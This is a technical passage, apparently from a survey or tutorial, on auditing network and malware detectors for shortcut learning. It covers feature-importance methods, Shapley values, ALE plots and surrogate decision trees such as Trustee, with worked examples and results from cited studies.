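Half of Monday's records are attacks, and so are half of Machine 1's, so the day and the machine each carry 0 bits about the label. Together they carry 1 bit, which determines the label completely. This is the exclusive-or pattern, which *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses as its standard example of information that exists only in a combination. A neural network could learn this shortcut, while AMI and one-feature rules would give both fields the lowest possible score. A shallow decision tree might also miss it, because standard training chooses one split at a time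 and neither field improves the first split.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a text dataset with this property. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they hid the label in a pair of code words, one in each sentence. No model given only one of the sentences could beat chance, while a model given both could score perfectly. They also found a weaker case in real data, where a model given only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, although the noun looked useless to a human reader.

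Real collections are seldom balanced as exactly as the laboratory example, so each field would usually carry some information, but perhaps too little to rank near the top. Scoring pairs of fields would detect the shortcut in that example. With 200 fields, the 19,900 pairs are manageable, but there are more than 1.3 million triples. Combinations also have many more distinct values than single fields, which makes chance agreement with the label more likely. A more practical option is to train a flexible model on only the suspect fields, all together. If it predicts the label well on held-out data, the fields contain a usable shortcut, even if none of them ranks highly alone.

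The same reasoning applies to datasets on which simple rules fail. Features whose benign and malicious values overlap individually may still distinguish the classes in combination. D'hooge and colleagues conclude from such overlap that no method will perform adequately on CTU-13, but Nadeem and colleagues' boosted model did well above chance there without the start time and source port, although it kept the destination port.

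### Predictive fields that a model does not use

A high score shows that a detector could use a field, but not that it does. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on the same kind of sentence-pair task. A model that saw only part of the input was right 70% of the time on one dataset, so a shortcut was available. They then took 600 examples that simple models could answer and edited the part of the input that the first model had not seen, so that the correct answer changed. A model trained on the full input gave the new answer in 75% to 90% of cases for seven of the eight types of edit, and in 42% for the eighth. It mostly did not rely on the shortcut, but the 42% result suggests that it sometimes did.

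*Bias in the Shadows* contains similar evidence from network traffic. The study blanked suspect fields for two models, a decision tree and a pre-trained network called NetMamba, on six of the 19 datasets. Blanking addresses and ports lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.8 and 10.9 percentage points. The study reports that blanking the server name also consistently lowered accuracy, but in its own results accuracy rose in four of the 12 comparisons. The fields ranked for the other 13 datasets are only suspected shortcuts, because nobody has checked them against a trained model.

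A field's AMI rank is also a poor guide to how much a model relies on it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separately varied how well a feature predicts the label and how easily a network can learn it. Deep networks often relied more on the easier feature, even when another predicted the label better. A field in the middle of an AMI ranking may therefore influence a detector more than the one at the top.

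## Ranking the features a whole detector relies on

An auditor can measure which fields a trained detector uses, and may find shortcuts that the screen missed. In the laboratory with swapped machines, for example, if a detector has learned the combination of day and machine, scrambling either field cuts its accuracy from 100% to 50%.

### Permutation importance

Researchers call this kind of scrambling permutation importance. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, but it works with any detector. The auditor shuffles one column of the data, so that each record receives another record's value, and runs the same detector again without retraining it. The importance of field *j* is

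average loss with *j* shuffled − average loss on the original data

where the loss is any measure of error, such as the share of wrong verdicts. In the original invented laboratory, machine M sent half of the records. Shuffling the sender therefore reduces the sender rule's accuracy from 99% to 50%, an importance of 49 points. Shuffling the ports changes nothing.

The auditor has to run this test on data that contains the suspected shortcut. M sent no records on the new network, so the column has only one value there and shuffling it has no effect.

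Tree-based detectors also have built-in importance scores, which measure how much each feature's splits improved the fit during training. These scores are less trustworthy. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) shows that a feature's score can fall when the model is changed to rely on it more. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, note that split-based scores can also favour features with many possible split points, which ports and timestamps have.

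### Shapley values

SHAP attributions come from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. For feature *i* out of *d* features, it is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, and *v*(*S*) is the detector's average output when only the features in *S* are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, there are two orderings, each with a weight of one half.

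Suppose a detector in the invented laboratory gives these scores, and labels anything above 0.5 an attack:

| Ports contacted | Sent by M | Sent by another machine |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 20 or fewer | 0.65 | 0.06 |

Its average score over the laboratory's records is 0.50. Take a record that M sent to more than 20 ports, which scores 0.95. To hide a feature, SHAP in its most common form fills in values from other records. Half the records came from M and half contacted more than 20 ports, so the score averages 0.80 if only the sender is known and 0.60 if only the ports are known. The two attributions are

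- sender: ½ [(0.80 − 0.50) + (0.95 − 0.60)] = 0.325
- ports: ½ [(0.60 − 0.50) + (0.95 − 0.80)] = 0.125

The Shapley values for a record add up to the difference between the detector's score for that record and its average score. If the score is 0.95 and the average is 0.50, they add up to 0.45. To rank features globally, the auditor computes Shapley values for every record and averages each feature's absolute values, since positive and negative values would otherwise cancel. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) made this practical for tree-based models with an algorithm that computes exact Shapley values in polynomial time.

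The mean absolute Shapley value measures how far a feature moves the output, whether or not that makes the verdicts more accurate. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduces a loss-based version called SAGE. It uses the same formula, but *v*(*S*) becomes the amount by which knowing the features in *S* reduces the detector's average loss. In this example, with squared error as the loss, knowing only the sender reduces the average loss by 0.212, knowing only the ports reduces it by 0.082, and knowing both reduces it by 0.233. The sender's SAGE value is therefore ½ [0.212 + (0.233 − 0.082)], or about 0.18.

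| Measure | Sender | Ports |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance (accuracy) | 49 points | 0 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| SAGE (squared error) | 0.18 | 0.05 |

All three measures rank the sender first. The ports get zero on the first measure because they change this detector's scores but never move a score across the 0.5 threshold.

### How the output changes with a feature's value

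A ranking shows that a detector relies on the start time, for example, but not which start times it treats as malicious. A partial dependence plot does. For each value *x* of a feature, the auditor sets that feature to *x* in every record and averages the detector's outputs:

PD(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(record *i* with the feature set to *x*)

A plausible curve has a security explanation. For example, a flood detector's output should rise with the number of packets and stay high. A start-time curve that is high only during the hours when the researchers staged their attacks is suspicious, and so is a narrow spike at one value. A detector that had learned to rely on the 11,595-byte replies in the denial-of-service data that Flood and colleagues examined would probably show such a spike. Sharp steps alone are weak evidence of a shortcut, because tree-based models produce them everywhere.

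Averaging can also hide a real effect. In the laboratory with swapped machines, changing the day from Monday to Tuesday changes the prediction for Machine 1's records from attack to benign and for Machine 2's records from benign to attack, yet the partial dependence is 0.5 on both days. Individual conditional expectation plots, which draw one curve per record, would show the two groups' curves crossing.

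A second problem is that setting a feature to *x* in every record creates combinations of values that never occur. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) plots to avoid this. The auditor divides the feature's range into short intervals. For the records in each interval, the auditor moves the feature from the lower end to the upper end, leaves everything else unchanged, and averages the change in output. Adding up these averages from left to right gives the curve. If the output rises by an average of 0.02 between 100 and 200 packets and by 0.30 between 200 and 300, the curve climbs to 0.02 and then to 0.32.

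Accumulated local effects (ALE) changes a feature's value only slightly in each record, so the altered records stay close to real data. A yes-or-no feature, such as whether an app requests a permission, can't change slightly, so ALE can't keep its altered records realistic in this way.

In *Explainable AI in Android Malware Detection*, Yu (2024) compared four global methods on Android malware detectors. Partial dependence was the most stable (93.97%) and accumulated local effects (ALE) the most effective (100%). The Morris method, which measures how the output responds to changes in one feature at a time, was the most robust (95%).

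### When two fields are copies

All of these methods can fail when features are correlated. Suppose the laboratory also records each sender's hardware address, which identifies M as well as its network address does. Suppose too that a detector takes a majority vote among the network address, the hardware address and the ports. The two addresses always agree, so they outvote the ports, and the verdict on every real record still depends only on the sender.

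| Measure | Sender, one field | Ports | Each copy, two fields | Ports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 49 points | 0 | 4.5 points | 0 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| SAGE (squared error) | 0.24 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Rise in partial dependence or ALE | 1.00 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |

The first two columns of figures describe the plain sender rule, and the last two describe the majority vote. The two detectors give identical verdicts on the laboratory's records, but the shortcut looks much weaker in the majority vote. When the auditor shuffles one address, the two addresses still agree on about half of the records. On the rest, the ports break the tie and are right 90% of the time, so accuracy falls only to 94.5%. If the detector instead took a majority vote among three copies of the sender, shuffling any one would leave accuracy unchanged, and all three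 would look unimportant.

Retraining without one field has the same weakness. Covert and colleagues point out that two perfectly correlated features would both look unimportant in such a test, because the retrained model can use whichever feature remains.

The problem also appears with real data. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* trains a random forest on tumour measurements, many of which are correlated. The forest is 97% accurate on test data, yet shuffling any single feature in the training data lowers accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

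Correlation can also push scores up. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depends on ten features with known weights, two of them correlated at 0.9. In random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair scored higher than three other features with the same weight, and often higher than one with a larger weight. This happened because shuffling one member of the pair creates combinations with few or no training examples nearby, so the model has to extrapolate, and a flexible model's output there can be far from the truth. Linear models extrapolate correctly in this simulation, so their scores kept the features in the right order.

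### Grouping related features

The usual remedy is to treat correlated features as a unit. A scikit-learn example clusters features by rank correlation, keeps one from each cluster and retrains the forest, which is still 97% accurate. The resulting ranking is usable, but it describes the retrained model, and an auditor needs to know about the existing one. It is better to keep the detector unchanged and shuffle all the fields in a group together, so that each record gets the whole set of values from another record. Shuffling the two addresses together restores the full 49 points.

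Automatic clustering requires someone to choose a threshold, and rank correlation suits quantities better than labels such as addresses. An auditor can instead use knowledge of the protocol to group features, for example by putting together every field that could identify a host or a recording session. A high score for a group shows that the detector relies on something in the group. If the group mixes legitimate features with suspected shortcuts, the auditor still has to separate them.

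### Breaking or keeping correlations

Every method that hides a feature has to put something in its place. It can draw the replacement from all records, which breaks the feature's correlations with the others, or only from records that match on the features that remain, which keeps them. Consider a detector that reads only the network address and ignores the hardware address. If these are its only two inputs, the SAGE values are:

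| | Network address | Hardware address |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations broken | 0.24 | 0 |
| Correlations kept | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Breaking the correlations between features produces scores that show which features the detector uses, while keeping them produces scores that show which features carry information, so a field the detector never uses can receive half the credit. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) makes the same criticism of SAGE. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with correlations kept, but their practical algorithm breaks them, which they say makes the scores better reflect how the model works.

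Breaking correlations means testing the detector on records that could not exist. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a regression model of house prices. The average price was about 22.5, and the model predicted 6.0 for one house, yet SHAP gave the tax rate an attribution of 448. SHAP had computed this using artificial houses with predicted prices as low as −1,000. The effect was small for a neural network and a random forest trained on the same data.

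Preserving correlations makes correlated features look less important. Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that, in Hooker and Mentch's simulation, the true importance of each feature in the correlated pair falls from 0.1667 to 0.0332 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, below the 0.0438 of a feature with half the weight. Borgonovo and colleagues accept this because they want to measure the information that no other feature provides. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider it as serious an error as extrapolation and propose a score built from local changes, as in ALE, to avoid both.

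Zhu and Apley's argument is the stronger one for finding shortcuts. A shortcut shared by five fields is no less dangerous than one in a single field, but a measure of unique information would score all five near zero. An auditor can start by scoring fields with their correlations broken, grouping related fields so that fewer of the artificial records are impossible. If a field's high score then falls sharply when the correlations are kept, other fields carry the same information, and deleting that field alone will probably not remove the shortcut. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise warns against using a global Shapley score as a rule for choosing which features to keep.

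### Clustering many explanations

Clustering local explanations, as Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) does, can separate strategies that a single ranking merges. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe the procedure for images:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image of interest, using LRP.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size.
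3. Link each map to its most similar neighbours, forming a graph, and compute the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from it.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues. If the maps fall into *k* well-separated groups, the *k* smallest eigenvalues are close to zero and the next is clearly larger.
5. Inspect examples from each group.

SpRAy found four strategies in an image classifier's explanations for the class "horse". One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two relied on a source tag, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images. About a fifth of the horse images carried the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier changed its answer to "horse". SpRAy also showed that a second classifier recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges of the image, which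 the researchers had missed when they inspected the explanations by hand.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to larger datasets by projecting the results onto a two-dimensional map for visual inspection. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or when very few examples lacked the usual link between shortcut and label.

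Someone still has to work out what the members of a cluster have in common. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes automated that step for sound in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (September 2026). They masked short segments of each clip to measure how much each one affected the classifier's output, and kept the top 10%. Six audio-language models then described those segments. For each of the six, a text model condensed the descriptions of 30 clips per class into five concepts. The researchers kept a concept if it came up for at least three of the six models.

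To test this, they trained classifiers on clips in which the target sound always came with a second sound, such as applause with laughter. They then compared each classifier's recall, averaged over the target class and all other classes, on test clips with and without the second sound.

| Target and second sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter |
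| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None related to clocks |

The first four drops were statistically significant, so those classifiers had learned their shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four, but wind appeared only as "continuous sound". The dog classifier was a negative control. It could have used a clock as a shortcut but had not learned to, and the method correctly did not report one.

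Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but they had only one such control, and they knew which sound to look for. For a classifier trained on applause without laughter, the method also returned "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". They attribute "explosion" to a misheard recording and the other two to background sounds in the clips. An auditor who did not know which sound to look for would have had to investigate all three.

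None of these clustering studies tested a security detector. The closest example in Nadeem and colleagues' survey is a tool by Becker and colleagues for a detector of malicious domain names. The tool clusters the network's neuron activations so that analysts can look for bias and the causes of errors. Those clusters show which inputs the network represents similarly, but they do not directly show which features decided the verdict. In principle, SpRAy should be easier to apply to network records than to images because every column has a fixed meaning. It could separate out the 100 records of a rare attack whose shortcut disappears in an overall average, but these studies did not test whether it does so reliably on real traffic or malware.

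### Models that are readable by design

The auditor can avoid many of these difficulties if the detector itself is simple enough to read. An additive model computes

score = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₐ(*x*ₐ)

for *d* features, where each *f* is a curve that depends on one feature only. The curves are the model, so plotting them all gives a complete account of it. Zhu and Apley take the variance of a feature's curve over the data as the natural measure of its importance. Without extra terms for combinations, such a model also cannot learn the shortcut in the laboratory with swapped machines.

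Fields that duplicate each other can still mislead the auditor. An additive model could give M's network address a weight of 3 and its hardware address 0, or 1.5 each, or 10 and −7. Each pair sums to 3 and produces the same scores on the laboratory's data, so the auditor has to add up the curves of related fields before judging any of them.

Small decision trees are also readable. Nadeem and colleagues argue that people can predict a tree's output for a new record almost trivially by following the record's path through it, whereas they could not make such predictions from SHAP and LIME explanations of the team's botnet detector. They recommend readable models where possible, although only 25.9% of the studies they reviewed used one. They also expect readable models to lose less accuracy in security than in other fields, partly because spurious features are so common.

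Their own botnet tutorial gives mixed support, because the small tree performed about as well as the boosted model only when both could use the start time and source port. This result comes from one tree on one dataset, and a larger tree or an additive model might have done better.

A model's readability also depends on its inputs. Nadeem and colleagues mention studies that replaced feature names with integers, which made readable models opaque. An additive model of thousands of individual bytes would be no easier to interpret.

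Readable models make the most sense for detectors that use a moderate number of meaningful features and lose little accuracy by being simple. If a simple model would lose too much accuracy, a small decision tree trained on the same labels can still expose simple shortcuts in the data. To find out whether the opaque detector uses these shortcuts, the auditor has to train the tree on the detector's outputs instead of the labels.

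## Extracting a decision tree or rule set from a detector

A surrogate is a readable model, usually a small decision tree or a list of if-then rules, that an auditor trains to predict a detector's verdicts from the same features. Unlike a ranking of features, a tree shows thresholds and combinations, such as "attack if the computer contacted more than 20 ports in under a second". Fidelity measures how good the imitation is:

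fidelity = records on which the tree and the detector give the same verdict / all records tested

Suppose a detector in the invented laboratory ignores the sender and labels a record an attack whenever the computer contacted more than 20 ports. Training a one-split tree on the true labels would give the auditor a different result from training it on the detector's outputs.

| Tree trained on | Rule it learns | Accuracy | Fidelity to this detector |
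|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | Attack if M sent the record | 99% | 89.2% |
| Detector's outputs | Attack if more than 20 ports | 90% | 100% |

The tree trained on the labels reveals a shortcut in the data that the detector doesn't use. The tree trained on the detector's outputs is less accurate, but it describes the detector correctly.

### How Trustee builds a tree

Some earlier methods for extracting trees fixed the maximum size in advance, which usually lowered fidelity. Others produced trees too large to read, or worked only for certain kinds of model. Trustee, a tool from Jacobs and colleagues, grows a large tree with high fidelity and then prunes it. It needs only a dataset and the ability to query the detector.

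1. Run the detector on every record and use its output as the record's label.
2. Draw a random sample of these records and split it into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a decision tree on the training part.
4. Find the test records on which the tree and the detector disagree, and add copies of them to the pool, labelled with the detector's outputs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 *N* times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
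6. Rank the branches of that tree by how many records each one classifies, and prune all but the top *k*.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 *S* times, which gives *S* pruned trees.
8. Measure how often each pair of pruned trees gives the same verdict, and return the tree with the highest average agreement.

Step 4 makes the tree's mistakes more common in later samples. Suppose the pool holds 10,000 records, and Trustee draws 2,100 for training and 900 for testing. If the tree disagrees with the detector on 18 of the 900, the pool grows to 10,018 records. Those 18 now appear twice, so later samples are about twice as likely to include them. In Jacobs and colleagues' tests, the step made little difference when the trees were small. For a detector whose trees reached 1,491 nodes, it reduced their size by roughly 20% and raised fidelity by 2% to 3%.

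Step 8 guards against an unlucky sample. Suppose trees A and B agree on 98% of records, A and C on 82%, and B and C on 81%. The average agreement is 90% for A, 89.5% for B and 81.5% for C, so Trustee returns A. When Jacobs and colleagues ran the tool 50 times on one detector without this step, most of the trees agreed closely with the others, but a few averaged only about 80% agreement.

Choosing the most typical tree makes sense for a general description of the detector. An auditor looking for shortcuts should also read the trees that Trustee discards, because one of them may contain a suspicious branch that the typical tree lacks.

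### Choosing the settings

Jacobs and colleagues suggest a starting value for each of the four settings.

| Setting | Suggested value | Benefit of a higher value | Cost of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*, number of pruned trees | 10 | Less risk of returning an unusual tree | More computing time |
| *N*, trees trained for each pruned tree | 50 | More corrections and more trees to choose from | More computing time |
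| *M*, sample size | 30% of the data | Each tree trains on more of the data | More risk of overfitting |
| *k*, branches kept | 10 | Higher fidelity, with more of the rarer behaviour visible | More for the expert to read |

With these values, Trustee trains 500 trees. If the sample is too small, the trees underfit, and *S* will probably need to be larger to compensate. To tune the settings, Jacobs and colleagues recommend comparing a tree's fidelity on training data with its fidelity on test data. A wide gap suggests that the tree has overfitted its sample.

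The choice of *k* matters most for finding shortcuts. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the smallest branches often reflect decisions that the detector has overfitted to its training data, so an auditor can usually ignore them. But a shortcut for a rare attack can also be in a small branch. If an attack makes up 1% of the records, pruning will remove its branch when ten others each cover more than 1%. Random sampling from unbalanced data makes this worse, so it helps to balance the classes before extracting the tree.

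Rerunning Trustee with a larger *k* may produce a different tree, rather than more branches of the same one, because the random samples will differ. An auditor who wants to see more branches should save the unpruned tree and prune it again less severely.

### Reading the trust report

Trustee produces a trust report along with the tree, showing the features and thresholds at each split, the number of records on each branch, and how the values of the main features are distributed. An expert can check the report for several warning signs, each of which can have an innocent explanation.

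| Warning sign | Possible fault | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A handful of features classify most records, or all of one class | The detector has learned a shortcut | The task is simple |
| The detector's accuracy barely changes after retraining without its top feature | Other fields carry the same spurious signal | Several legitimate features measure the same thing |
| The values in the main branches look unlike real traffic | The detector will fail on out-of-distribution data | The expert is wrong about what real traffic looks like |

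Jacobs and colleagues treat the sign in the middle row as strong evidence of spurious correlations, but add that the expert should confirm this by analysing the features. The sign alone shows only that the features are redundant. A flood of packets raises the packet count, the byte count and the packet rate together, so a flood detector that uses no shortcuts would also still work without any one of them.

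Jacobs and colleagues say that someone who knows the data and the protocols has to investigate each sign in the trust report, which does not diagnose anything by itself. They also point out that one confirmed shortcut shows that a detector is untrustworthy, but finding none doesn't show that it can be trusted.

### A perfect match on VPN traffic

Their most instructive case is a neural network that Wang and colleagues published in 2017. It classifies traffic as VPN (sent through the encrypted tunnel of a virtual private network) or non-VPN. Its features are the first 784 bytes of each capture file. Wang and colleagues reported precision and recall of at least 99.9% for both classes.

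Trustee extracted a tree with three splits. It matched the neural network's verdict on every original test case, for a fidelity of 1.00. Jacobs and colleagues compute fidelity as an F1 score that treats the network's verdicts as the correct answers. The main split labelled a sample as VPN if byte 49 was at most 17. The other two splits, on bytes 43 and 47, each corrected the verdict for only about 1% of the samples.

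None of these bytes has anything to do with whether traffic uses a VPN. All the non-VPN samples contained an Ethernet header, the 14 bytes that carry the hardware addresses of the sender and receiver on a local network, but about 90% of the VPN samples lacked one. So the same position held different information in the two classes from byte 40 onwards, as Jacobs and colleagues explain in later slides.

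| Byte | Most VPN samples | Non-VPN samples |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Link type 101, meaning no Ethernet header | Link type 1, meaning Ethernet |
| 43 | Part of the packet's length | Part of the receiver's hardware address, always 0 |
| 47 | Part of the fragment offset | Part of the sender's hardware address |
| 49 | Protocol number, 6 for TCP or 17 for UDP | Part of the sender's hardware address |

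A protocol number of 6 or 17 always satisfies the main split. The corresponding byte of a hardware address is usually larger than 17, but it was smaller for two of the machines that generated non-VPN traffic, so the tree needed a correction.

The tree suggests that the neural network relied on bytes 43, 47 and 49. Jacobs and colleagues tested this by changing those bytes in the VPN samples to resemble those of random non-VPN samples. If the network had followed the tree's logic, it would have misclassified every VPN sample. The researchers then overwrote longer stretches of the file.

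| Bytes changed | Network's average F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes had no measurable effect, but changing the first 128 bytes, about 16% of the input, lowered the network's average recall to 0.555, little better than chance.

Jacobs and colleagues explain that the network used other shortcuts. One candidate is byte 23, which directly encodes whether Ethernet headers follow but does not appear in the tree. The score fell further once the altered range included byte 23, which fits that explanation, but the range grew by 32 bytes at once, so the results do not isolate the effect of byte 23. The first 128 bytes can also include legitimate information, such as packet lengths, and overwriting them creates files unlike any in the training data. The tampering shows that the network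 depended heavily on the start of the file, but the case that it used an artefact also rests on what those bytes mean and on the missing headers.

### Why a perfect match can mislead

Permutation importance misses a shortcut when a detector takes a majority vote over three copies of it. A tree extracted from such a detector can also mislead, even when it matches every output. In a toy example, the copies A, B and C are each 1 in every attack record and 0 in every benign record, and the detector labels a record an attack if at least two of them are 1.

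A decision tree trained on this detector's outputs needs only one split. If it splits on A, for example, the records on each side all have the same verdict, so training stops and B and C never appear in the tree.

| Record | A | B | C | Detector | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected attack | 1 | 1 | 1 | Attack | Attack |
| Collected benign record | 0 | 0 | 0 | Benign | Benign |
| Attack with A flipped | 0 | 1 | 1 | Attack | Benign |
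| Attack with A and B flipped | 0 | 0 | 1 | Benign | Benign |

On the collected data, the tree's fidelity is 100%. If the auditor flips A in every record, the tree changes all its verdicts and the detector changes none, so fidelity drops to zero. The VPN result follows the same pattern, except that the "copies" are dozens of misaligned bytes and the network combines them in a more complicated way.

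The collected data cannot rule out other explanations either. Three yes-or-no fields have eight possible combinations, but only two of them occur in the data. A detector could label the other six in 2⁶ = 64 different ways and still match the tree on the collected data. One of these detectors uses only A, another uses only B, and another takes the majority vote. Fidelity on the collected data measures only whether the tree and the detector produce the same outputs there, so it doesn't show that they compute them in the same way.

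A tree can therefore split on a feature that the detector never uses. If the detector uses only B, the tree may still split on A, because A predicts the detector's outputs equally well. This may also be true in the VPN case. The score did not change after tampering, which we would expect whether the network used bytes 43, 47 and 49 along with many others or ignored them completely.

Trustee's agreement step would not reveal the problem. If one run produced a tree that splits on A and another produced one that splits on B, the two trees would agree on every collected record, and Trustee would rate them as perfectly stable. An auditor can also compare which features the *S* trees use. Trees that use different features but give the same verdicts suggest duplicate signals.

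The auditor can also look for duplicates without changing the detector, by hiding A from the tree and retraining the tree on the same outputs. If the new tree splits on B with the same fidelity, B carries the same information. The auditor can keep hiding fields this way until fidelity falls, then change all the hidden fields at once and see whether the detector's verdicts change. In the toy example, the hidden fields would be A, B and C, and flipping all three would reverse every verdict.

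Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to six other published models, including a detector of the Heartbleed attack, the intrusion detector nPrintML and the anomaly detector Kitsune. They report a fidelity of 0.99 for all six. The toy example suggests that high fidelity is only a minimum requirement. Without it, a tree may misdescribe much of what the detector does. Even with it, the possible shortcuts found in the tree still need an intervention test.

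### Rules for detectors trained only on normal data

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and flags whatever differs. This approach is appealing because it needs no examples of attacks. Some detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal traffic, the autoencoder reconstructs similar traffic well, so the detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

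Such a detector can still learn an artefact, because it learns what is normal from the data the researchers choose. If they recorded benign traffic only on a Monday and included connection start time as a feature, the detector might treat every later connection as abnormal. It would then flag all of Tuesday's traffic in the test data, harmless connections as well as attacks.

Extracting a tree from an anomaly detector is difficult when the auditor has only normal data. The detector labels almost all of these records normal, so the tree's training data contains few or no records labeled anomalous, and the tree cannot learn the detector's decision boundary.

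Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rules Refine the Riddle*, address this problem with GEAD, a method that turns a deep anomaly detector into a set of rules. They applied it to network intrusion detection and system logs, and deployed it in an industrial control system. They describe three uses for the rules: comparing what a model has learned with expert knowledge, comparing two models, and combining a model's knowledge with an expert's. The first is the most useful for finding shortcuts, because a rule based on an artefact should look wrong to someone who understands the traffic.

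*Interpreting Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Security via Rule Extraction* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a different method, which divides the normal data into regions and then searches for the detector's boundary around each one.

The dividing step uses what they call an interior clustering tree. An ordinary decision tree chooses splits that separate the labels, but here there are no labels, so this tree uses the detector's score *f*(*x*), an estimate of how normal a record is. For the records at a node, let *p* be their average score, and define the impurity as *I* = 2*p*(1 − *p*). The tree picks the split with the largest gain:

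gain = *I*(node) − (share going left) × *I*(left) − (share going right) × *I*(right)

Suppose half the records at a node are web traffic with an average score of 0.98, and the other half are database traffic with an average score of 0.90. The average for the node is 0.94, so its impurity is 0.1128. The two halves have impurities of 0.0392 and 0.18, which average 0.1096. Separating web from database traffic therefore gives a gain of 0.0032. Splitting continues until the scores in a node are nearly equal, only one record remains in it, or the tree reaches a maximum depth.

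The method assumes that records of the same kind get similar scores, but records of different kinds can get similar scores too. If a detector gives web and database traffic the same scores, the gain from separating them is zero, and the method might put them in the same region.

The search for the boundary, called compositional boundary exploration, works on one region at a time:

1. Draw the smallest box that contains all the region's records that the detector considers normal. The box has a lower and an upper limit for every feature.
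2. For each feature, place several points on the corresponding sides of the box, and sample more points just outside them.
3. Query the detector and keep the points with the lowest normality scores.
4. Estimate from pairs of points which direction lowers the score, and take a step that way.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a point falls below the detector's threshold. Its value for that feature becomes the new limit.
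6. If the search runs out of steps and the score has hardly changed, leave the feature out of the new limits.

The final rule for a region combines the tree's splits with these limits, and the original box always remains acceptable. For example, a rule might accept traffic with an average packet size above 101.68 bytes and connections longer than 12.61 seconds. A record that matches none of the rules is an anomaly.

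Duplicate signals can also make this search fail. If the detector takes a majority vote over three copies of a signal, moving one copy past the limit does not change the verdict, so step 6 may leave all three out of the new limits. The sampled points also vary slightly in their other features, which could sometimes prevent this omission.

### How faithful the rules are

Li and colleagues extracted rules from four types of detector on three network datasets. The detectors were autoencoders, variational autoencoders, one-class support vector machines (which draw a boundary around the normal data) and isolation forests (which look for records that a few random splits can isolate). In a follow-up, *Ano2Rule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the same algorithm and added a fourth dataset, CIC-IoT, which contains traffic from internet-connected devices. Each cell below gives the fidelity of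 their rules, followed by that of Trustee when it also had only normal data.

| Detector | CIC-IDS2017 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | TON-IoT | CIC-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.984 / 0.487 | 0.995 / 0.516 | 1.000 / 0.477 | 0.927 / 0.887 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.962 / 0.155 | 0.896 / 0.364 | 1.000 / 0.381 | 0.931 / 0.960 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.928 / 0.539 | 0.993 / 0.362 | 0.951 / 0.794 | 0.967 / 0.071 |
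| Isolation forest | 1.000 / 0.454 | 0.995 / 0.424 | 1.000 / 0.748 | 0.888 / 0.105 |

The rules were more faithful than Trustee's trees in 15 of the 16 comparisons. Five of the 16 fidelity results in the paper's table are below 0.95, although *Ano2Rule* reports fidelity above 0.95 on every dataset in its text.

The comparison also depends on withholding attack data from Trustee. Jacobs and colleagues had given it a balanced mix of normal and anomalous packets for Kitsune, which is how it reached 0.99. An auditor with some recorded attacks may therefore do well enough with Trustee, but one with only normal data should use a method designed for it.

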